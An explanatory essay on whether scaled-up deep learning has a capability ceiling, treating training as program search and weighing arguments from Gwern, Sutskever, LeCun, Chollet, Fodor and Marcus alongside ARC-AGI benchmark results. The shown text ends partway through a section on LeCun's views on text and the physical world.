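# Can scaled-up deep learning reach any level of capability, and why is it hard to predict what training will produce?

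## Training a neural network as a search for a program

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a neural network, a computer system with many adjustable numbers, learns a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Over the past decade, developers have improved it largely by using bigger networks, more data and more computing power ("compute"). This scaling produced the language models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants. Researchers disagree on whether deep learning has a ceiling, a level of capability (measured by success on tasks) that it cannot pass however much compute and data it gets. They also struggle to predict, before a training run, what the finished system will be able to do. Describing training as a search through a huge space of possible programs puts both problems in the same terms.

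### How training works

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and a large model has billions of weights. Most current models use the transformer design, whose "attention" mechanism lets the model draw on the most relevant parts of its input at each point.

The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them to reduce a single quantity, the loss. For a language model, the loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, or token. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −log p. In base 2, that is one bit for p = 1/2, three bits for p = 1/8 and zero for p = 1.

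Gradient descent does the adjusting. For every weight, the computer works out how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step. An optimiser is a rule that turns slopes into steps, and SGD is the simplest one.

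Developers first run this process on an enormous body of text and other material. This stage, called pretraining, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model tries tasks, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. When an automatic check determines the reward, for instance by running code against tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Many models now also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This gives the model more sequential computation, since each step becomes input for the next.

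### The program-search view

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2025) described training as specifying an objective and then letting gradient descent "search the program space" for networks that do well on it. Zach Furman (2026) set out the idea at length in *Deep learning as program synthesis*.

Furman compares a neural network to a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip manufactured as a generic grid of logic components that an engineer then configures into a particular circuit. The network's architecture is like the grid, and its weights are like the configuration. Every configuration of a given chip takes up the same number of bits, even though one may produce an elaborate circuit and another leave most of the grid idle. Similarly, two networks can have the same number of weights while one carries out a far simpler computation because many of its units never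 fire.

A "program" here is any solution built from simple pieces that each act on only a few inputs, whether or not it is written as code. For example, a logic gate takes two or three bits, and a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads one cell of its tape at a time. The limit on inputs matters because a piece that took in the whole input could be a lookup table. A table for adding two 20-bit numbers would need a row for every pair, which is 2^40 rows, or about a trillion, while a circuit that adds digit by digit and carries needs about a hundred gates. A learner that has found something like the circuit can add pairs it has never seen, which a learner that has only stored rows of the table cannot do.

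One commenter on the essay objected that a network with its weights filled in is already a program, so the claim must be that training favours simple functions, meaning simple mappings from inputs to outputs. Furman replied that the weights implement an effective program, which in turn computes the function. Gradient descent works on that implementation, so two networks that agree on every possible input can still have different gradients and change differently with further training.

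The simplest way to search for a program is to list candidates and test each against the data. With ten possible operations per line, there are 10^50 programs of fifty lines, so this soon becomes infeasible. Explicit methods can be more efficient than that, but *Can you train a neural network using an SMT solver?*, a piece on training networks with automatic logic solvers, puts the usual size of their programs at tens or hundreds of operations, compared with millions of weights in a modern network. Gradient descent instead holds one setting of the weights and changes all of them slightly at every step, using only local slopes, which is why Furman thinks of it as building a program up. He compares this with Solomonoff induction, an idealised learner that weighs every possible program by its length. He leaves open why a local method should achieve anything similar with a feasible amount of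 computation, which he calls the search problem. He offers the whole view as a hypothesis.

A reader with a doctorate from a program-synthesis laboratory objected to his title because "program synthesis" is an established term for practical techniques that generate programs from specifications, examples or existing code. The reader suggested "program induction" instead. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025) surveys one part of that field, where the learned programs use symbolic primitives and often include neural components. The weights of an ordinary network contain no such ready-made symbols. The term "program search" avoids confusion with program synthesis.

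The same reader objected that fitting a program is only a fancier kind of curve-fitting, and asked what the view adds. Furman replied that linear regression searches a narrow class of functions that the practitioner picks in advance. A deep network's search space includes practically any function that a computer can evaluate efficiently, and training somehow still finds a function that works.

### What steers the search

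The program that training finds depends on the data, the objective, the architecture and the optimiser. The clearest evidence comes from toy problems, where researchers can compare the resulting programs.

Training data can affect which program gradient descent finds. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) shows this with a copying task, in which a trigger token occurs more than once in a sequence and the model has to reproduce the token that followed it earlier. A one-layer transformer can do this with an induction head, a mechanism that looks back for the earlier trigger and copies the token after it. It can also take a shortcut and copy from a memorised position. If the distance between triggers varies enough across the training sequences, gradient descent finds the induction head. Otherwise it finds the shortcut, which fails on sequences unlike those in training. The paper proves this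 only for a simplified early phase of training, but experiments with standard training showed a similar switch. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports a related shift in other toy settings, including linear regression. As the training tasks grew more diverse, transformers went from behaving like memorisers to behaving like generalisers.

The training objective can matter even when the task stays the same. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) gave models a star-shaped graph, with several arms leading out from a centre, as a shuffled list of edges. The model had to write the path from the centre to the tip of one named arm. In standard training, the model predicts each node while seeing the correct nodes before it, so from the second node onward it only needs to look up the next edge. Only the first node requires planning, and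 models trained this way failed to learn it. Models learned the task when they were trained to write the path backwards from the tip, where the graph permits only one next step, or to produce the whole path without seeing the correct earlier nodes.

Architecture affects the procedure more subtly. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, as on a clock face with 59 hours. A network with ordinary attention placed the numbers around a circle and added their angles, which requires multiplying inputs, and attention makes that possible. A network with its attention fixed at a constant also used circles, but it averaged the two points and computed which slice of the disc the midpoint fell in. This can be done with an absolute value instead of multiplication.

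The researchers could tell the clock and pizza algorithms apart by the score each gives to a candidate answer c for inputs a and b. In the clock algorithm, the score is cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is a multiple of 2π/59. The pizza algorithm multiplies this by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, so its score also depends on how far apart the inputs are. When the researchers isolated individual circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its outputs and the clock formula about 75%. Whether these count as two programs depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that both carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, a way of recovering a number from its remainders.

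In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025), Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a digit-recognition task, one after another, from the same starting weights. With Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how changing one weight alters the slopes of others, the network forgot less of the earlier tasks than with SGD or the widely used AdamW, and its internal representations took up fewer dimensions. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that, on financial time series, the optimiser can determine which function training selects even when the test errors are statistically indistinguishable. Furman suspects that such choices mostly affect efficiency, and that the important thing is using gradients at all. These small experiments do not refute him, but they mean that a test score cannot identify which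 program training found.

### Three meanings of "in principle"

The statement that deep learning can "in principle" reach some capability may mean that the capability is:

- representable: some setting of the weights does the task;
- findable: training would arrive at such a setting, given unlimited compute and data;
- affordable: training would arrive at one with compute and data that people could actually muster.

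A puzzle called parity shows how the answers can differ. Each input is a string of n bits, labelled by whether the number of ones in k fixed positions is odd or even. The positions are hidden, and the network has to work them out from labelled strings.

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. Parity is easy to represent, since a two-layer network with k hidden units is enough, and training can also find it. Across fifteen network set-ups, with n up to 30 and k up to 4, SGD found the bits within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs at some learning rate. The researchers also proved that SGD converges on suitable two-layer networks.

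The search can take an impractical number of steps. A guess with three of four bits right agrees with the label exactly half the time, no better than a guess with none right, so accuracy does not show when a guess is close. With a constant level of noise, gradient descent on any architecture needs a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k. The bound does not give an exact count, but n^k indicates the scale. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, n^k is 10^30, which would take about 30,000 years at a billion billion steps a second.

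About a hundred correctly labelled examples would almost certainly be enough to identify the right ten bits, so the difficulty is not a lack of data. If all the labels are correct, Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations, solves the puzzle quickly. If even a small share of the labels is wrong, researchers believe that no algorithm can avoid the kind of lengthy computation that gradient descent requires.

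For the star-graph task, an earlier step is in doubt: whether standard next-token training can learn a solution. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) treats this as an open question, though it notes that language models can express a solution.

### What counts as the paradigm

Many disputes about whether deep learning has a ceiling depend on which method is meant. The narrowest is pretraining alone, which is next-token prediction on a fixed body of data. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) cites the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun among those who have argued that this objective is poorly suited to planning. It also reports that models reliably solve the star-graph task when trained with a different objective, which makes them look both ahead and back along the sequence. The original failure on that task is therefore evidence about next-token training, but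 rather weak evidence about neural networks in general.

A broader candidate, the scaling paradigm, is the full current recipe of pretraining, then reinforcement learning, then extra computation at use, with improvement coming mainly from more compute and data. In passages quoted on Willison's site (Willison 2025), Karpathy called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards the new major stage of 2025, through which models learned to break problems into intermediate calculations. He added that it gave so much capability for the money that it took up compute originally intended for pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at use. Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, still regards pretraining as the required foundation, but he names a different focus of development for each year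 from 2022 to 2025. An argument against the 2022 recipe may therefore not apply to the current one.

The widest scope is all deep learning, including architectures and objectives that nobody has invented yet. It would be a very strong claim to say that all of this has a capability ceiling, so denying it is a weak claim, which implies nothing about the systems that companies are now building.

Learning parity from noise-free labels shows how much the answer can depend on the scope of the question. A network trained directly on thousand-bit strings, each labeled with the parity of the same ten hidden bits, would need an impractical amount of compute to find those bits by gradient descent. A language model that has learned to write and run code can find them in seconds by programming Gaussian elimination.

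## The view that the search has no ceiling

Some researchers think that deep learning could reach any level of capability, given a large enough network and enough varied training data. The pseudonymous writer Gwern set out a well-known version of this view in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Under his "strong scaling hypothesis", once researchers find an architecture that scales, such as the transformer, they only need to train ever larger networks. On this view, more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data.

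Gwern was responding to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. It had 175 billion weights, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2. Although OpenAI trained it only to predict the next token, it learned to carry out new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Its loss fell about as far as earlier trends had suggested. According to Gwern, the AI company DeepMind took a different approach, working out the components of a mammalian brain one at a time and scaling up each of them.

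He says scale helps because, with enough examples, a general method takes less space than memorising them. A network can probably store tens of thousands of worked sums in the space a general method for addition would take, so memorising is the simpler solution at first. But no network can store every sum on the internet.

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), Gwern describes intelligence as "sufficient compute applied to search over programs" to predict or optimise something, where the best program is relatively long. He still considers this view broadly correct, although the essay lists anomalies that it does not explain.

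### Brains and networks as computers

The case begins with the claim that a computer can produce intelligent behaviour. In a 2025 speech, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave the "one sentence summary" that the brain is a biological computer, so a digital computer should be able to do the same things (The Decoder, *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes AI will shape everyone's life*).

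A more general version is the physical Church-Turing thesis, the idea that a computer can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. Nobody has proved it, and Sterkenburg (2026) writes in *Solomonoff Induction* that the stance that nature is computable is hard to evaluate. The case for AI doesn't depend on the full thesis, because brains are physical networks that produce intelligent behaviour, and few researchers believe that neurons do anything a computer could not imitate.

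This view also assumes that artificial networks are general enough to hold whatever program intelligence requires. That assumption has solid support, since large enough networks can approximate any continuous function. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) adds that attention and step-by-step reasoning have moved leading models towards general-purpose computation. Networks can therefore probably represent human-level capability. The brain is weaker evidence that gradient descent would find that capability, because evolution produced the brain by a different process.

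### What predicting text requires

The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that language models can become more capable than the people who wrote most of their training text, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose that a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. The person who wrote the list only had to choose primes and multiply them. A model that processes the text from left to right has to factor each product to predict what follows, which is extremely hard when the primes are large.

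Ordinary text poses similar problems. The results section of a scientific paper reports the outcome of an experiment, which perhaps nobody could have predicted. An author may spend hours on a passage, while the model has to predict each token in a limited number of steps. Even a human mistake is harder to predict than to make, because the person making it does not have to foresee it. An ideal predictor would have to, and it could reproduce the mistake without being prone to it.

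Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being a human. Some commenters objected that people also face tasks they could always do better. A defender of the essay replied that there is always room to improve at practically every task, including playing chess and calculating digits of pi. That makes Yudkowsky's claim correct but fairly weak. The training objective keeps rewarding improvement past human level, but rewarding a network for factoring large numbers does not teach it to factor them, and Yudkowsky said that GPT obviously would not learn to. Another commenter considered the question academic by 2024, because developers were no longer training models only to predict human text.

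Gwern tried to estimate how much understanding lowers a model's loss. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits to predict each character. Learning how often each letter occurs lowers this to about 5 bits, and learning to spell lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. People reach about 0.7 bits, and Gwern argued that the remaining gap contains nearly everything people would call reasoning or common sense.

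Gwern gives the example of a sentence saying that Janelle ate some ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. A model that has not learned how pronouns work would give "he" and "she" equal probability, which adds one bit to its loss. Spread over the roughly seventy characters of the sentence, that is less than 0.02 bits per character. An error that no fluent speaker would make therefore hardly affects the average, and rare errors of logic affect it even less. Gwern concludes that the last small reductions in loss are the most valuable.

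But such a faint signal may take an enormous amount of text to learn from. Matching the human loss is also not enough for human-level capability. Gwern later noted that even models as small as GPT-2 appear to predict the next token better than people do, but do much worse on practical tasks.

### Solomonoff induction

The ideal behind the no-ceiling view is a learner that considers every possible program. It must prefer some programs to others, because data alone do not determine a prediction. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an unknown function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a number in the same range. Given 4, 8 and 11, it returns the same number each time. The obvious guess is that it always returns its input, which would give 0 for 0. But the formula x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), calculated modulo 19, fits the same three observations and gives 9 for 0. There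 are 19^16 functions that fit, or about 288 billion billion, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers for 0.

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a preference for short programs. Solomonoff induction treats every program as a predictor and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. A program that is ten bits shorter than another therefore starts with 1,024 times its weight. The learner predicts with the weighted mixture of all the programs, and as data come in, weight shifts towards the programs that predicted well. If program p gives a sequence x the probability P_p(x), the mixture gives it

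P(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p) P_p(x)

where the sum runs over all programs. No term in the sum is negative, so P(x) is at least as large as the term for any single program, 2^−ℓ(p) P_p(x). The total loss on a sequence is −log₂ of its probability, which gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of p + ℓ(p)

The mixture therefore loses to any computable predictor by at most about the length of that predictor's shortest program.

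For example, suppose that a 1,000-bit program predicts some sequence well. The mixture's total loss will exceed the program's by at most about 1,000 bits, however long the sequence is. Over a million symbols, that is an average of about 0.001 bits per symbol. If the program predicts a binary sequence perfectly, its own loss is zero, so the mixture's total loss is at most about 1,000 bits. Whenever the mixture's best guess is wrong, it has given the correct bit a probability of one half or less, which adds at least one bit to its loss. It can therefore make at most about 1,000 wrong guesses.

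Specialised predictors can still do better than the mixture on particular sequences. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the example of a string of zeros, where a machine that only predicts zeros loses nothing and the mixture loses a little. Program length also depends on the programming language, and the bound can be large when the competing predictor uses background knowledge. Ebtekar and colleagues propose giving the programs access to all the information the learner already has. They prove that another predictor can then beat the mixture only to the extent that its code contains additional information about the data.

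Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, because it is incomputable. It would require knowing which programs run forever without producing anything further, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this. Sterkenburg also gives a short proof, based on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that no computable predictor can be universal in this way. For any computable predictor of binary sequences, we can construct a sequence in which each bit is one to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. The predictor then incurs a loss of at least one bit at every step. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program can generate it by simulating the predictor, and that program would predict it perfectly.

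This limit applies to every trained network and to the procedure that trains it. It concerns sequences constructed to defeat one particular predictor, and it would apply to human brains too if they are computable, so it is hardly a ceiling in the usual sense. But it means that supporters of the no-ceiling view can claim only that larger systems get closer to the ideal.

### From the ideal to gradient descent

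Ebtekar and colleagues think frontier AI systems roughly approximate Solomonoff induction, though they describe the evidence as preliminary. A researcher named Lucius proposed one explanation in a talk, which he discussed with two critics in *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*. Suppose all programs are 1,000 bits long and some function needs only 100 bits. The other 900 can take any values, so 2^900 programs compute the function. If another function needs 500 bits, only 2^500 programs compute it. Similarly, a simple solution in a neural network leaves many weights free to vary, so it takes up a larger share of the possible settings. Picking at random from the settings that fit the data would therefore probably produce a simple solution.

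The critics, Kaarel and Dmitry, pointed out that gradient descent can only reach solutions through a series of local improvements, rather than picking them at random. They gave the example of parity, which has a simple solution that gradient descent struggles to find. Kaarel suspected that gradient descent could not directly invent most mathematical concepts at any scale that fits in the universe, though a system it had produced might invent them by thinking. Lucius agreed that the talk had simplified things, but replied that small steps could gradually add up to good rules for thinking, which could then take the search in directions that look nothing like small steps.

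Solomonoff induction also differs from a network in ignoring running time. It gives two programs of the same length the same weight even if one takes a second to run and the other a billion years. A network can do only a limited amount of computation for each token.

The premises about brains, networks and prediction therefore support the claim that networks can represent high capability and that the training objective would reward it. They leave it uncertain whether gradient descent would find it even with unlimited compute, and more uncertain whether it would do so with a practical amount. Gwern himself noted that many algorithms solve AI in theory but would need computers bigger than the universe, and he asked why text prediction should be any different. It might require more text than exists, or the networks might absorb more and more facts without learning to reason. He had never found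 the theoretical argument convincing, but GPT-3's performance persuaded him.

### The Bitter Lesson

The main evidence for these bets is historical. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that across 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had eventually beaten methods based on human knowledge. Sutton himself now criticises language models.

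He gives four examples. Many computer-chess researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. About twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers used to program systems to look for features such as edges, but later neural networks learned from data with much less built-in structure.

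Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Building in human knowledge helps at first, but he thinks it eventually holds progress back, whereas search and learning "seem to scale arbitrarily". Ebtekar and colleagues note that since his essay, vision researchers have continued the trend by largely replacing the networks he praised with designs that have even fewer built-in assumptions.

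This record is a good reason to bet on general methods, but it does not favour any particular one. The statistical models that won in speech recognition later lost to deep learning, and the search program that beat Kasparov hardly used learning. Each advance also needed someone to find a method that could use the extra computation. The record is therefore compatible with deep learning continuing to improve, and also with another general method replacing it.

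Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, distinguish a weak scaling hypothesis, that loss on new data falls with compute according to a power law, from a strong one, that new abilities emerge as the loss falls. The weak version is testable because it would be false if the loss stopped falling. They consider the strong version unfalsifiable as it stands, because it does not specify which abilities will appear or when. If an ability fails to appear, supporters can always say that the model was too small. Gwern had acknowledged in 2020 that he did not know what larger models would learn, and that as far as he knew, nobody else did either.

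### Sutskever's change of position

Sutskever was one of the most prominent supporters of scaling. In the talk *Inside OpenAI* (Stanford eCorner, 2023), he started from the assumption that artificial neurons may not be very different from biological ones. If so, a large network that is very good at guessing the next word may not be very different from a person speaking.

In a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he rejected the idea that next-token prediction could not surpass human performance. He argued that to predict text well, a network has to understand the people who wrote it, including their thoughts and feelings. It might then be able to work out what someone with far greater mental ability would do, even though no such person exists. But he said this would work only to a decent degree and "not indefinitely". He also expected training data to run out eventually,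 and thought it quite likely that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not take the exact form of the systems then in use.

He left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. In his second interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025), he called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said it had given way to another age of research, "just with big computers". He said a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything.

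Sutskever's main reason was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and learns every technique. He would expect a student who did well after only 100 hours to have the better career. Evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but it cannot have prepared them for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. Sutskever took this as a sign that people have a better way of learning. He acknowledged that human neurons may instead do more computation than researchers think, in which case matching people could be harder.

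This change also suits his business. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion, less than its largest competitors, so it would benefit if ideas mattered more than scale. He had previously worked at OpenAI, which was betting on scale.

He does not now claim that deep learning has a ceiling. When Patel mentioned that one useful component might be difficult to learn, Sutskever replied that there was "nothing deep learning can't do". He regards people as proof that better generalisation is possible, and said he had ideas about how to achieve it that he could not discuss publicly. The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) reports that he posted a clarification after news coverage presented the interview as a declaration that scaling was over. He wrote that scaling current methods would continue to bring improvements and would not stall, but that "something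 important" would still be missing.

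## The view that the method has a built-in ceiling

Sutskever expects new ideas to take deep learning past its present limits. Other researchers think the current way of building AI has a ceiling that no amount of compute and data will lift. The essay *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* cites a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of the 475 AI experts surveyed thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis sees a roughly 50% chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the online AI magazine Transformer.

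A person can doubt that scaling will succeed without believing in a ceiling, for example because of the cost. Arguments for a ceiling mostly concern one part of the method, such as predicting text or keeping the weights fixed after training. Several people who make these arguments are building other kinds of neural networks.

### Errors that accumulate

Yann LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025. His best-known argument concerns autoregressive models, which write one token at a time and take each token they have written as input for the next. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reproduces the formula from his slides. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

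P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01, the probability is 37% for 100 tokens and about 0.004% for 1,000. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the probability halves about every 70 tokens when e is 0.01 and about every 700 when e is 0.001.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the error rate is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) points out in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman responded by asking whether training might make the process correct itself.

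Recovery changes the result completely. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. Suppose that a system on track goes wrong with probability e = 1% at each step, and a system off track gets back with probability r = 10%. After many steps, the probability of being on track settles at

r / (e + r) = 0.1 / 0.11 ≈ 91%

and stays there however long the answer becomes.

An automatic checker can help even more. The program Lean, for example, checks each step of a mathematical proof. If a checker catches every wrong step and the model gets three independent attempts at each, a step fails only if all three attempts are wrong. With e = 1%, that happens one time in a million, so a thousand steps would all succeed about 99.9% of the time. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that misunderstands a problem may make the same mistake three times.

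Even if a model could never recover from an error, the formula would not imply a ceiling. If a better model has a tenth of the error rate e, it can write answers about ten times as long with the same chance of success. LeCun's conclusion requires that e cannot keep falling, which the formula does not show.

Miranda proposes measuring how success changes with length in systems that have a checker. A steady exponential decline would support LeCun, while a curve that levels off would count against him. Recent mathematics already makes the pessimistic reading hard to defend. OpenAI mentions in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. One unrepaired error can ruin a proof, and finding a proof like this takes far more than 700 tokens.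 Even if LeCun's argument held, it would apply only to neural networks that generate answers token by token.

### Interpolation and new programs

François Chollet, an AI researcher formerly at Google, has a different objection. In a passage on Willison's site, he describes language models as "a big curve fit to a very large dataset" that work through "memorization and interpolation". Interpolation means estimating what lies between known examples. Chollet contrasts both with assembling a new program for a new task.

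Suppose a puzzle requires the solver to find the largest shape in a picture, mirror it and colour it according to how many holes it has. All three operations may be familiar, but perhaps no earlier puzzle combined them. A person can often work out the combination from two or three examples. Chollet thinks a model that interpolates will fail if its training included nothing similar. He has also attributed some of the apparent progress of language models to human annotators, who fix one weakness at a time.

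Chollet designed a test of this ability, called ARC-AGI. In its first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover what their actions do and what the goal is. In testing, people could solve all of the games.

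For a while, the results supported Chollet. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report. When ARC-AGI-3 was new, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, based on 160 replays, found that in one common failure, the models correctly identified an action's local effect but misunderstood how the game worked overall.

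Scores then rose within months. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of the 2026 competition reached 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2. The table gives scores for leading commercial models from Faisal's article and from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | ARC-AGI-3, provider's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
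| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's set-up also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The large gap between the two columns suggests that many of the remaining failures come from forgetting. OpenAI found the same with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when it could keep its reasoning. With this change, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

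ARC-AGI-3 also measures efficiency, because a player could otherwise win by trying everything. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games and calculated the median number of actions among those who completed each level. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

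Some of the systems that do well literally compose programs. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a competition entry in which several copies of a language model each write and test programs that transform the grids. Another stage then inspects and revises their answers. The entry scored 87.22 on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. For ARC-AGI-3, the agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, and scored 75.56.

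These results can be read as support for Chollet's proposal to combine deep learning with program synthesis. In January 2025 he announced a company, Ndea, to pursue it (The Decoder, *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*). But in Frieder's system, a language model writes the programs. GPT-6 Astra's scores in the table also did not depend on running code; ARC Prize tested it with a code sandbox separately. Chollet may have been right about models that only predict text and answer immediately, but his argument no longer works against the full scaling paradigm, which adds reinforcement learning and long reasoning when the model is used.

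ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, so they leave out much of what makes real situations difficult. Still, Chollet did more than most critics to say in advance what result would count against his view, and models have now achieved that result.

### Variables and the language of thought

Joar Skalse's *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* summarises an argument about the human mind by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, which others have since turned against neural networks. People can have thoughts they have never had before, such as that there are no elephants on Jupiter. Anyone who can think of a blue block on top of a red one can also think of a red block on top of a blue one. Fodor explained both abilities by proposing that thought, like language, combines parts according to rules, so the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings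 of the parts and how they fit together. If neural networks do not represent things this way, they should hit a limit at some point.

Skalse finds the argument fairly persuasive but its conclusion suspiciously strong. A related version in the same essay concerns variables, which let a program apply one rule to any input. Suppose a simple network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, is trained to copy binary numbers, but only odd ones, so the last bit is always 1. The rule "copy every bit" fits the data, but so does "copy the other bits and always end with 1". Each output bit has its own weights, so learning to copy the other bits doesn't help the network copy the last one, and it will not reliably copy even numbers.

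This is a real weakness of that architecture, but transformers apply the same weights at every position and can use attention to move information between positions. The induction head described earlier, which can copy any token, comes close to an operation on a variable, but training produces it only if the examples vary enough. Whether a network uses variables depends on its architecture and data, and researchers have to examine the network to find out.

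Fodor's argument is also hard to apply to all neural networks. If he was right that people have a language of thought, then the brain, which is a network of neurons, has one. The argument could then show that artificial networks have not learned such a structure, but it could hardly show that networks cannot have one.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, has argued for nearly a decade that AI should build symbolic models of the world. GPT-6 Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 looked much like what he had asked for. The model invented a compact notation for each game to record the lengths of moving parts, the coordinates of controls and the order of planned moves. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called this "extraordinarily vindicating".

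It vindicates Marcus's view that symbols are useful. It also counts against the view that scaled-up networks cannot use them, although, as Marcus complained, outsiders know little about how the system works. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and expects the model to do best where answers can be verified and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. At the end of 2024, he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about ten tasks for AI. In September 2026, Marcus knew of no system that had succeeded at any of them.

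Fodor's argument is the broadest of those for a ceiling, since it would apply to any kind of deep learning that lacks structured representations. A network that learned a rule and then applied it reliably to things unlike any in its training would refute the argument. GPT-6 Astra's play is evidence that a network can do this, but only in small artificial worlds.

### Text and the physical world

LeCun's more recent statements rely less on compounding errors and more on what text leaves out. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports his remarks at an event in Seoul in October 2026. He said that language models do well at programming and mathematics because these involve predictable sequences, while most information about the world is much harder to predict. He added that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a car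 that can drive itself everywhere. In late November he repeated that training on text alone can never produce human-level intelligence, according to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

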